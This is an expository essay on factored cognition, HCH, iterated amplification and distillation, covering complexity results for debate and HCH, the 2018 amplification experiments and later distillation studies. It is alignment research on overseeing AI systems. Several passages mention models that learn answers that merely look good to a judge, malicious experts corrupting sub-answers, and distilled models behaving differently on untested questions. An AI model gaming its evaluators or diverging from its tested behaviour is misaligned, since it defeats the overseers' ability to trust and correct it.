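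So if a tree fails on a problem that some program can solve, the workers could have run the program but didn't find it, as Stuhlmüller concluded in his 2018 talk. Symbolic AI had the same difficulty with finding a good way to split a problem. Korf's subgoals saved an enormous amount of search, but only once somebody had found good ones.

Zhu argues that people could find the programs too, if they thought for long enough. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the argument fails if some people would never find the proof. Christiano thought that chimpanzees fall below the threshold for eventually succeeding, and that most people above some level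 of intelligence are past it. Even if he was right, the argument is about one person thinking for two billion years, and it would take a further step to extend it to people who forget everything after 15 minutes.

Universality is a weak requirement, since even a cheap laptop meets it. A tree of workers could run a large neural network one multiplication at a time, each calculating correctly, without anyone understanding the answer. Zhu lists as an open problem whether people can safely decompose every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors"; if they can't, there is little reason to use people.

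Running a program this way also requires nearly perfect workers. If each makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, the chance of completing a computation without errors is 37 per cent for 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 steps. Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several fallible answers into a more reliable one. If workers answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. These figures assume that workers make mistakes independently, which you can't expect from copies of the same person looking at the same workspace.

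### Asking how to approach the question

If finding the program is the hard part, the workers can delegate that too. Given problem #1, the top worker asks, "What approach should we take to #1?" rather than splitting the problem herself. She gets back #2, a pointer to a method, and then asks, "What is the result of applying #2 to #1?"

In the example of investing $100,000 to do the most social good, a small budget for the first question might produce an obvious plan, such as listing some charities and estimating what each achieves. With a larger budget, workers could investigate which estimation methods have been accurate in the past, and might recommend something completely different. The top worker doesn't have to think of the method or be able to read all of it.

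Stuhlmüller considered this in some ways the most important of his examples, because he doubted that people choosing decompositions directly would be enough to produce very good answers. You can repeat the step by asking how to look for an approach, but eventually someone has to answer using their own judgement, and a larger planning budget doesn't guarantee a better plan. Knoblock's ALPINE also planned how to plan, but it chose only the levels of abstraction, in a world that people had already described for it.

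### Meta-execution

In the approach just described, the worker decides whether to ask for a plan. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, removes that decision. Whenever the system would have shown a workspace to a worker and asked for an action, it instead starts a second tree with a question like "What should an agent do with workspace #1?" and uses the answer as the action. Choosing each step of the first tree therefore takes an entire second tree.

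The people in the second tree may see very little of the original problem. In Ought's example, #1 stands for "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and #2 stands for a word that starts with one letter and continues with a list of others. A worker who opened everything could spell out the question, but most decisions don't require it. Christiano splits the output in the same way. To get a string of text from the tree, the system asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and so on, down to questions with yes-or-no answers.

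Pointers are useful for two reasons. If a worker chooses an action without opening a pointer, that choice applies to anything that might be behind it. Pointers may also improve safety, because some text might mislead or manipulate anyone who reads it in full, and workers who examine it in small pieces may avoid the effect.

It isn't obvious what this extra layer adds to strong HCH and pointers. A reader asked about it on LessWrong in *What does meta-execution without indirection look like?* and guessed that without the layer, the tree would start with the specific question you want answered, while with it, the tree starts with the general question of what the agent should do next.

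Every layer multiplies the number of calls. If the original tree takes 1,000 actions and choosing each one takes 1,000 calls, the total is a million calls. If another layer handles each of those calls in the same way, the total is a billion. Christiano's version had a budget of operations. Each message a worker sent or piece of data they viewed used one operation, and he gave a billion as an example of a starting budget.

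### What complexity theory says

Universality implies that a tree can run any program, but it doesn't account for how much data the problem has or how much fits into a question. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei first applied it to an alignment proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won.

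"AI Safety via Debate" models the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such algorithms can solve the problems in the class P on their own. The paper shows that if both debaters play optimally, this judge can reach the right answer on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. For example, suppose one debater claims that White can force a win in a game like chess. The judge can't check every line of play, but if the claim is false, the other debater can reply with a move that refutes it, and the judge has to follow only one line.

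Evan Hubinger extended this to HCH and other methods in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He again assumed a person who can solve exactly the problems in P. The person can consult the model during training, and the model can be as powerful as necessary. He says a method "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person could follow a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly.

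In the construction for weak HCH, the person has a Turing machine that solves the problem. The person receives the entire tape in the question, performs one step, and asks the model what happens from there. An optimal model answers just as the person would, so this continues until the machine stops. The tape has to fit in the question, so its length is at most polynomial and the method reaches PSPACE. In strong HCH, pointers let the tape grow indefinitely, and the method reaches R, the class of problems for which some program always halts with the right answer.

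Hubinger improved the weak HCH result about a week later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, by not sending the tape at all. EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Suppose a machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. It may use far more tape than anyone could put in a question, but the number 2¹⁰⁰ itself has only 31 digits. So you can ask, "What is in cell 12 at step 2¹⁰⁰?" That depends only on what was in cells 11, 12 and 13 one step earlier, and on whether the head was there. You ask about those three cells, and the workers who answer ask about the step before that, until someone reaches the first step, where the contents are known. (This is the version a reader sketched. Hubinger's counts cells from the position of the head.)

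With the later result included, the ranking looks like this, and each class contains the ones above it.

| Class | Problems it contains | Method |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | imitating a person directly |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | debate |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | weak HCH |
| NEXP | those where a yes answer has a proof that takes exponential time to check | debate with cross-examination |
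| R | solvable at all | strong HCH |

These are lower bounds, so a method might solve harder problems than its row shows. They also don't measure how many worker calls the tree would need. If every question about a cell leads to three more, tracing 40 steps takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calls, while a computer would just run the 40 steps. Most of those calls repeat earlier questions, since only 1,681 of the questions are distinct. The number of calls doesn't affect Hubinger's proofs because the model supplies each answer in a single step.

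Both the PSPACE and the EXP results depend heavily on the assumption of an optimal model. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, so a model that answered them correctly for inputs of every length would need more than polynomial time, however someone trained it. One reader of Hubinger's post argued that this undermines the case for the safety of such methods, since that case is about optimal models and nobody can build one. Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news, but said researchers would need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal. Irving and his co-authors had already noted that without optimal play, debate can solve only the problems whose solutions the judge can check directly, a class called NP.

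The class P doesn't describe what people can compute, either. Another reader observed that he could solve small cases of a problem thought to be outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and attention.

The definition of access also requires only that a good strategy exists, even if nobody knows how to find it. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but that fact helped nobody before the proof was found. The person in Hubinger's proofs starts with a Turing machine that already solves the problem, so the proofs skip the search for a program, which the universality argument left as the hard part.

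The same reader found the original debate result more persuasive than the newer ones. Its proof narrows a disagreement down to one line of argument, which is also why people hope debate will reward honesty in practice. The HCH proofs simulate Turing machines, and he didn't expect a real system to work that way. Hubinger thought it reasonable to treat his results as something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful each method is in theory.

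## How distillation is meant to avoid the exponential cost

Hubinger can ignore the size of the tree in his proofs because an optimal model gives each answer in a single step. Ought and Christiano hoped that a trained model could do roughly the same in practice. In his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller said Ought's main advantage over symbolic AI was that it could accept exponentially large computations, because nobody planned to run them.

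This changes what counts as a good decomposition. Suppose you want to know the probability that a patient has a disease, and 30 yes-or-no facts are relevant, some of which you know from tests. You can list every combination of the 30 facts with its probability, cross out the ones that contradict the tests, rescale the rest to add up to one, and then add up the probabilities of those in which the patient has the disease. This gives the right answer by definition, and every step is easy to check, but there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A programmer would look for a shortcut, but Stuhlmüller was happy to keep the slow method as long as it was correct, and to let a trained model approximate the result.

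### Reusing answers and imitating steps

Stuhlmüller considered two simpler remedies before distillation. One was to store answers and reuse them. Before showing someone a workspace, the system checks whether anyone has already seen an identical one and, if so, repeats what that person did. This helps because many steps are routine. For example, workers applying an operation to every item in a list always check whether the list is empty, apply the operation to the first item, and continue with the rest. If the items are behind pointers, these workspaces look much the same whatever the list contains.

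When sub-questions repeat, storing answers can eliminate the exponential growth. It would cut the number of calls needed to trace a Turing machine back through 40 steps from about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to 1,681. A reader of the talk pointed out the similarity to dynamic programming, a standard technique that solves each overlapping subproblem once and saves the result. Storing answers doesn't help with the patient, because all 1.07 billion combinations are different. It also helps little when people write their questions in ordinary language, because two workers will rarely see exactly the same text.

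The other remedy was to train a model to imitate single steps, including in workspaces nobody had seen. Such a model has to detect when it can't predict what a person would do, and leave those workspaces to people. When it acts, it has to be right nearly every time, because even rare mistakes add up over many actions. Ought studied this problem in a separate project on predicting people's slow judgements, and found it hard to make any non-trivial predictions with its data.

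Automating most of the steps would not be enough, even if the model imitated people perfectly. Suppose a tree needs 2³⁰ calls and a model answers 90 per cent of them. People still have to answer about 107 million, which at 15 minutes each is about 13,400 years of full-time work. If the tree doubles at each level, automating 90 per cent of the steps saves as much human work as removing log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of its 30 levels. Automating 99 per cent saves as much as removing 6.6 levels, and the model still has to carry out all the steps that people don't.

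The saving is much larger if a model can replace whole subtrees. If it could directly answer any question ten levels below the root, people would have to fill in only the 1,023 workspaces above that level, however deep the tree would otherwise have gone.

### The loop and what it costs

You can't train a model to replace a deep subtree by running many deep subtrees and recording their answers, because running them is what you are trying to avoid. Iterated amplification builds up to them one level at a time:

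1. Train a model, X₀, to answer questions as a person would without help.
2. Give a person a question and 100 copies of X₀. The person asks sub-questions, reads the answers and replies.
3. Do this for many questions, and train a new model, X₁, to give the same replies in a single step.
4. Go back to the second step, with copies of X₁ as the assistants, to get X₂, and so on.

If the training works, X₁ is as good as a person with 100 assistants. Someone who consults 100 copies of X₁ gets help equivalent to that of 100 assistants who each have 100 assistants of their own, but makes only 100 calls. After five rounds, X₅ can replace a tree with five levels below the root.

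Running that tree explicitly takes 1 + 100 + 100² + … + 100⁵ calls, or about 10¹⁰, for one answer. If each training round uses a million questions, and each question takes 101 calls (one for the person and 100 for the assistants), five rounds take about 5 × 10⁸ calls. That is a twentieth of the calls needed for a single explicit answer, and after training every answer takes one call. With b assistants, d levels and N questions per round, the explicit tree takes about b^d calls per answer, while training takes d × N × (b + 1) calls in total.

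| Levels below the root | Calls for one explicit answer | Calls for all training rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,101 | 202 million |
| 3 | 1,010,101 | 303 million |
| 5 | 1.01 × 10¹⁰ | 505 million |
| 10 | 1.01 × 10²⁰ | 1.01 billion |

For shallow trees, distillation pays off only if you have a lot of questions. With three levels, you would need about 300 answers to recover the cost. With ten levels, no one could run the explicit tree even once. (The table leaves out X₀ and the computation that goes into adjusting the models, which also grows with the number of questions.)

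Five million of the 505 million calls go to the person who coordinates the assistants. At 15 minutes each, that is 625 years of full-time work, so in practice a model has to learn the coordinator's job as well.

These figures assume that each model imitates its teacher faithfully. Suppose a model gets 99.9 per cent of questions right, its mistakes are independent, and the coordinator needs all 100 sub-answers to be right. The coordinator then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A model that copies the coordinator's replies perfectly is also right about 90 per cent of the time, so in the next round the chance that all 100 sub-answers are right is less than 1 in 20,000. The loop can therefore work only if the coordinator can notice bad sub-answers or do without some of them.

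The figures also depend on a million questions being enough in every round, however deep the tree. If each round needed ten times as many as the one before, the five rounds would take about 1.1 × 10¹² calls, more than a hundred times as many as one explicit answer takes. Stuhlmüller mentioned that the amount of training data must not grow exponentially, but said his talk wouldn't address this. He later gave a reason for optimism. When experts decompose a question, they are in effect writing an algorithm, and applying it to large existing collections of data can generate more sub-questions and answers to train on.

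Distillation is also limited because a network does a fixed amount of computation in one call. It can replace ten billion calls only if the answer has some regularity that allows a much shorter computation, and some problems have no such shortcut. Stuhlmüller expected that some domains "would almost certainly resist efficient distillation". He also thought imitation alone would be insufficient, and that training would need adversarial tests and ways for the overseer to examine the new model's internal workings.

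### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five artificial problems. In each, the model receives a set of facts, such as the connections in a network of points, and must answer questions about them. The full-sized problems had 64 elements. A short program, H, acted as the coordinator instead of a person and split the questions by a fixed rule. The last column shows how often the training process consulted H.

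| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule sends each of 64 items to another. Where does an item end up after k applications (k below 64)? | Ask where it is after half the applications, then where that item goes after the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | Given 64 definitions, some of which refer to earlier variables, what is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for the values of the variables in it, and combine them | 6,000 |
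| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | In a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links, how far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Each separate group of connected points has one labelled member. What is the label in x's group? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for the label in that point's group | 20,000 |

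H can look up individual facts, such as where the permutation sends a single item, and always gets the correct answer, but it never sees all the facts. It asks X, the model in training, all other sub-questions.

Four processes run at the same time. The first picks questions, has H answer them with X's help, and records every sub-question and reply. The second uses these records to train another model, H′, to imitate H. In the third, H′ and X answer many more questions together. The fourth trains X to give the same final answers directly. H′ does most of the coordinating because consulting H would take a person's time.

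At first, X answers at random, so its sub-answers are useless. But H can answer a few questions by looking up facts, such as where an item ends up after two or three applications of a permutation. X learns to copy those answers. H can then find the result of six applications by asking X twice about three. Once X has learned that, H can find the result of twelve by asking twice about six. X gradually learns to answer deeper questions, although no process ever runs a tree more than one level deep.

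The shortest-path task shows how much this can differ from an ordinary tree. To find the first point on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets another candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer. Workers carrying this out as a tree would never finish, because answering the question always begins with asking it again. This circularity is also a problem for the definition of HCH. The method works in the loop because X's current guess only has to improve a little each time.

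Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns the same task from correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, without seeing the correct answers to the questions it had to learn. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to generate the answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, compared with the tens of millions of correct answers that supervised learning needed. The researchers expected this difference to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question with help is easier than answering it alone, but they also expected to need many more queries.

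It helped to start training on problems of size 8 and move to larger ones each time X reproduced at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data. H′ queried an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one, which seemed to make training more stable. X also processed each set of facts once and reused the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

As X learned, it remained less accurate than the joint answers of H′ and X that it was imitating. At each depth, those joint answers were slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because H′ needed several correct sub-answers at once. In these experiments, the losses remained small and the loop was stable.

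The trees were also small. Even a pattern with six wildcards leads to only 127 questions, 64 of which are look-ups. So the experiments show that a model can learn from its own partly trained copies, but not that it can compress a tree of ten billion calls. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They also chose the training questions so that every sub-question H might ask was reasonably likely to appear among them. For real tasks, someone would have to construct such a set.

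They expect more because each decomposition only has to improve on what one copy of the model can do. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, their answers are still worth training on. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, a person could ask copies to estimate costs, forecast use and look for risks, then weigh up the answers. The split can be inefficient, and the copies can work one after another, so it matters less if the task is hard to do in parallel. But small improvements add up only if the next model keeps most of each one and the person can tell that the combined answer is better.

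### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned in a similar way. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win. A search procedure used these estimates to explore possible continuations, and so found better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as closely related to AlphaGo Zero's and to Expert Iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber applied to the board game Hex. The search corresponds to amplification, and training the network to distillation.

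AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that such a loop can produce large improvements. Within days, it went from random play to winning 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It is also evidence that distillation doesn't capture all the ability that search adds. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated the final program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, which chess players also use, and its network without any search at 3,055. With that gap, the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Anyone using iterated amplification could likewise give the final model some assistants when it answers, which would take 101 calls instead of one.

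Unlike Go, the tasks iterated amplification is meant for have no independent result to check answers against. The rules of Go determine who has won, so if the network overestimates a position, the results of games will eventually correct it. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the replies. If the person consistently overlooks something, every later model will learn to leave it out.

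### Why split the work and then throw the tree away?

Christiano and colleagues state that the decomposition serves only to produce training data, and that the final model may solve the task in a completely different way. The reader of Stuhlmüller's talk found this circular, since the small steps were meant to avoid training on high-level answers.

A later comment under the talk pointed to an answer Christiano gave in July 2019, in a post explaining why he supported Ought. He imagined someone who wants to pay experts for work too complex for that person to judge, and asked whether the person could divide the evaluation into smaller pieces, delegate each piece to other experts, and use the same method to make sure those experts also do good work.

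In the experiments Ought was running at the time, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a long article while reading only a few hundred characters of it. An honest expert gave one answer and a malicious expert gave the other. The judge could ask sub-questions, such as the best reason for preferring the first answer. Both experts could answer these too, and the judge could investigate their replies in the same way. The method failed if the malicious expert could get the wrong answer accepted by corrupting the replies to sub-questions.

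Training a model poses the same problem, Christiano argued, because training optimises whatever one can measure. If the measure is how good an answer looks to one person, a capable model will learn to produce answers that look good. The tree is meant to provide a better judgement for the model to train on. After the model has trained on it, nobody needs to run the tree again.

When a reader asked whether economists had already studied this problem, Christiano replied that their models usually assume someone can eventually observe the outcome, at least in part. He thought institutions depend on experts they trust, someone trusted who can follow an expert's reasoning, or results they can monitor, and he knew of none that did well without at least one of these.

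This is a good answer for questions too hard for any person to judge. It doesn't justify splitting questions that a person can answer unaided, but the loop doesn't require that. In the 2018 experiments, H answered the easiest questions directly and asked X for help only when it needed to.

But the reply leaves a problem for the safety argument. Ought wanted small, isolated steps partly so that people could check that the written reasoning had produced the answer, and a distilled model offers no such steps. In the 2018 experiments, X read all the facts at once, while H and H′ saw only the few they asked about. Christiano and colleagues considered it important that X could do this, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than looking at the whole. The distilled model gains this efficiency by giving up the structure that made the reasoning easy to check.

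The case for trusting the distilled models is an argument by induction. If you can trust X₁ on the questions it receives, you can trust a person who consults copies of X₁, since that person can see each sub-question and reply. If X₂ then faithfully reproduces what that person would say, you can trust X₂ as well, and so on for each further round. The weak point is the assumption of faithful reproduction, because a model could match its teacher on every tested question and still behave differently on others. Stuhlmüller later listed checking the distilled model as a separate task, and suggested that researchers might do it by examining the network's internal workings. So factored cognition can provide answers to train on, but trusting the result also depends on methods unrelated to splitting questions.

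### What language models have managed to absorb

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models to reproduce the results of slower reasoning in fewer steps. Most wanted to cut computing costs, but their work also tests the assumption that one model call can replace many.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) borrowed psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thought (System 2) and fast, automatic thought (System 1). They ran a slow method on questions without known answers, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the model to give the final answer immediately. To remove unreliable examples, they kept only consistent answers, for instance those that won a majority vote over several attempts. Meta's language model Llama-2-70B-chat was both teacher and student, so any improvement had to come from the slow method and the training rather than from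 a larger teacher.

One of the methods, Branch-Solve-Merge, closely resembles a single step of amplification. To judge which of two replies is better, the model lists criteria, scores the replies on each criterion in separate calls, and averages the scores. The other methods rephrase the question before answering it, remove misleading material from it, or write out the reasoning step by step (chain of thought). The figures below are percentages of correct answers or, for Branch-Solve-Merge, of agreement with human experts on conversations that weren't in the training data.

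| Method and task | Answering directly | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Rephrasing: tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Removing misleading material: trivia with a biased prompt | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge: judging replies | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 |
| Chain of thought: school mathematics problems | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

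The distilled judge agreed with people more often than Branch-Solve-Merge, the method it had learned from, and produced four tokens (short pieces of text) per judgement instead of about 2,063. It also changed its verdict less often when the two replies swapped places, doing so in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the full method. This is probably because Yu and colleagues trained it only on cases where Branch-Solve-Merge gave the same verdict in both orders.

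Much of the gain on last letters came from practising the task and not from the rephrasing, since the model reached 69.5 per cent when trained on its own direct answers, after similar filtering. For coin flips, the same control gave no improvement (54.5 per cent), which is better evidence that the model had learned something from the slow method.

Distillation failed on the mathematics problems, which come from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. The distilled model scored 7 per cent. Errors in the training data don't explain this, because 57 per cent of the answers there were correct, and a model that matched that accuracy would have scored far higher. Yu and colleagues say only that these problems require a very different kind of reasoning. A likely explanation is that each step depends on the result of the one before. A language model passes its input through a fixed number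 of layers before it produces the first token of its answer, and writing out intermediate results lets it go through those layers again for each step. Scoring a reply on five criteria doesn't require this, because no score depends on the others.

This failure is evidence against the idea that one call can absorb any amount of reasoning, but it doesn't directly test iterated amplification. The training tried to remove all the steps at once, using 7,461 questions. Christiano's loop would have started with one-step problems and moved on to longer ones as the model improved. There is some evidence that a gradual approach helps. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber removed the written steps a few at a time during training. Yu and colleagues report that this improved performance greatly, although it didn't match writing the steps out.

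Other work keeps some of the written reasoning. In *SMAGDi*, Aluru, Malik and Patankar (2025) trained a student model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to replace five language models that debate each question and have 40 billion parameters in total. The student kept 88 per cent of the group's accuracy on two question-answering tests. It still splits questions into parts and solves them, so the training removed the debate but not the decomposition. The training also used labels showing which intermediate steps were correct, and nobody would have such labels for the questions that factored cognition is meant to answer.

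In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) also distilled debates between models into a single model. They tried training on the debates' reasoning as well as their conclusions, and report that the student model kept much of the group's ability to reason and correct itself while needing no more compute to run than one model. They describe this as moving computation from use to training, the same tradeoff Stuhlmüller proposed in 2018.

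Researchers are still studying how much of its written reasoning a model can do without. In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati point out that the length of a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to how much computation a problem needs, so some of the text may be unnecessary. They vary how much of the teacher's reasoning a small student receives, and examine how learning to answer directly affects its performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues use competition mathematics to compare cutting the reasoning off after a set number of tokens, shortening it progressively during training, and training on shorter reasoning from the start.

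Distilling a model well enough to save money is easier than distilling it well enough for the loop. A company may accept 88 per cent of the accuracy at a fraction of the price. But if each of five rounds kept only 88 per cent of its teacher's accuracy, and amplification added nothing in between, 53 per cent of the original accuracy would remain. Each round of amplification therefore has to gain more accuracy than distillation loses. Yu and colleagues distilled each method once, and suggested repeating the process in a continuous training loop as future research.

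## Which failures of symbolic AI the plan answers

In Ought's May 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller said that if the plan reminded anyone of Good Old-Fashioned AI, this was "not by accident". Ought hoped to succeed where that tradition had failed, mainly because distillation would let it avoid running exponentially large computations. But even perfect distillation only reduces the compute needed to get an answer. Someone first has to find a computation that gives the right answer, and Stuhlmüller made the comparison while discussing a problem for which he wasn't sure how to find one.

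### Learning algebra in 15-minute pieces

The problem came from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and habits. A worker with 15 minutes has done none of this and doesn't have time to read the first half of the book.

Suppose the task is to prove that every group with a prime number of elements is cyclic. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements that follows certain rules, and it is cyclic if you can get every element by combining a single one with itself repeatedly. The proof starts with any element x except the identity, the element that changes nothing. The elements you get by combining x with itself form a group inside the original one. By a theorem from earlier in the textbook, the size of this inner group divides the size of the original. Since the original's size is prime, the inner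 group has either one element or all of them. It contains both x and the identity, so it has all of them.

Stuhlmüller said he was not entirely sure how to replace the student's gradual learning with something explicit. One could start by translating the relevant parts of the textbook into detailed representations of their meaning, stored as nested pointers. "Cyclic" would point to its definition, which would point to the definitions of the terms in it. Workers could then ask whether a proposition with meaning X implies one with meaning Y. For instance, someone who had never heard of groups could confirm that only 1 and the number itself divide a prime.

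That would let workers check the proof. It would be harder for them to think of collecting the combinations of x, which a student who has done the earlier exercises might try almost automatically. Workers could search the textbook for results that mention the size of a group, find the theorem, and look for a smaller group to apply it to. This might be enough here, but for harder problems they would need written substitutes for much of a mathematician's experience.

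### All the pairs of phrases

Ought's talk also covered judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers can easily judge this directly in their own language, but not in a language that none of them knows. Stuhlmüller wanted a system that could eventually exceed people, so it had to learn such abilities from data and couldn't rely on most of what the workers already knew. He suggested splitting the task so finely that workers hardly used their own grasp of language. They might start by working out a sentence's meaning from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases.

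A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 sub-phrases if the words must be next to each other. A 20-word sentence therefore has 210 sub-phrases, which form 210 × 209/2 = 21,945 pairs. If each pair went to one worker for 15 minutes, the sentence would take about 5,500 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. If any selection of words counts as a phrase, such as "turned off" in "turned the radio off", there are more than a million phrases to pair.

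| Words | Contiguous sub-phrases | Pairs of these | Selections of any words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 1,485 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 210 | 21,945 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 12,748,725 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Only the values in the last column grow exponentially. The number of pairs grows with the fourth power of the sentence's length, which is tolerable for computers but hard for people to keep up with.

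Symbolic AI already had a good way to handle this particular explosion. If every phrase consists of two smaller phrases side by side, there are about 1.8 billion ways to bracket a 20-word sentence. But they all reuse the same 1,330 ways of cutting one phrase into two, so a program that stores its results needs to consider each cut only once. Such parsers existed in the 1960s, and they still didn't understand ordinary English. In "The sofa didn't fit through the door because it was too wide," "it" means the sofa, but changing "wide" to "narrow" makes it mean the door. Going through all the pairs of phrases will match "it" with both candidates, but choosing between them takes some knowledge of sofas and doors.

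Stuhlmüller acknowledged that finding the right decomposition was "substantially harder" than judging the sentences. In notes he later added to Ought's talk, he admitted to a bit of sleight of hand in using fairly concrete examples, such as estimating a quantity from upper and lower bounds on its components. Problems far beyond the abilities of the person in charge would in effect require specifying general algorithms for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which seemed to him harder to get right.

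### When a slow method is good enough

Symbolic AI needed methods that were both correct and fast. If distillation works, a method only has to be correct, which is an advantage wherever search was the main obstacle. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so you can solve the problem of conflicting subgoals by trying every sequence of moves. Ten blocks have almost 59 million arrangements, so the same method is slow, but it is still correct. If a model can learn to reproduce its results, you don't need Korf's insight about adding another subgoal.

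Distillation might also help Dennett's second robot, since a trained model could imitate the result of considering every consequence of moving the wagon. But someone would still have to include the bomb in the description of the room.

With the blocks, anyone can see whether a plan has worked. But if you try to invest $100,000 to do the most social good by listing a billion plans and picking the best, nearly all the difficulty is in judging the plans. Imitating an enormous search with far less work is useful only if the workers can recognise a good result.

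Knowledge is a different problem from search. Workers can combine facts, but they can't conclude anything about sofas without some premise about sofas. If the workers supply the premises, the system depends on what people can write down, as Cyc did. If the premises come from data, the workers need a way to learn. A slow way would be to list every possible set of rules up to a certain length, discard those that conflict with the data, and give the shorter ones more weight. With a limit of 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ sets to consider. No one knows how to distil this process faithfully into a network. It's far easier to train the network on the data directly, but then ordinary machine learning supplies the knowledge and the tree of workers contributes little.

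A question is also easier to decompose if somebody has already worked out a method for answering it. Stuhlmüller was relatively optimistic about causal reasoning, including predicting what would happen if you intervened in a system. He could imagine workers carrying out algorithms like those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where each step makes sense by itself and slightly simplifies the problem. For questions without such an algorithm, someone still has to judge which approach to take.

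Dreyfus's objection about unstated skill looks especially damaging to factored cognition, which asks people to write out their reasoning in small steps. Ought's partial reply was that it wanted to record reasoning people would endorse, not reproduce everyday thinking exactly. Stuhlmüller accepted that making thought explicit would change it. An explicit method may also reach the same answer as an expert by a different route. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned to judge Go positions from the results of its own searches, without anyone interviewing Go players about how they judge them.

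Christiano thought that something similar could work for images. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue to a judge about what a picture shows. One debater might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and support this by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the left ear. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of workers could therefore classify the image by working through the argument in reverse, from pixels to ears to cat.

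Three rounds is very little evidence, and cats are an easy case because people can describe them. A reader objected that you may be able to tell two similar-looking people apart in photographs without being able to explain the difference. Translation raises the same difficulty, since someone who learned French from examples may be able to use that knowledge only by translating whole sentences. Christiano conceded that the tree would get worse at translation as the pieces got smaller, and might end up with nothing better than advice to consult a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the system learned when to rely on outside sources, including human translators, though it would then be using other people's skill without putting that skill into words.

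### Replacing the worker with a table

How much a worker can contribute depends on how much they see. A high-bandwidth worker can read as much as they have time for and use their ordinary understanding of it. A low-bandwidth worker sees only very short inputs, with everything else behind pointers. The examples in Ought's talk were towards the low end, with questions and answers of a sentence or two.

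Christiano considered going much lower. He felt fairly safe with workers who could receive only 10⁸ (100 million) different inputs, felt quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and wasn't sure about the range in between. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases, and even 10³⁰ inputs wouldn't quite cover all eight-word phrases.

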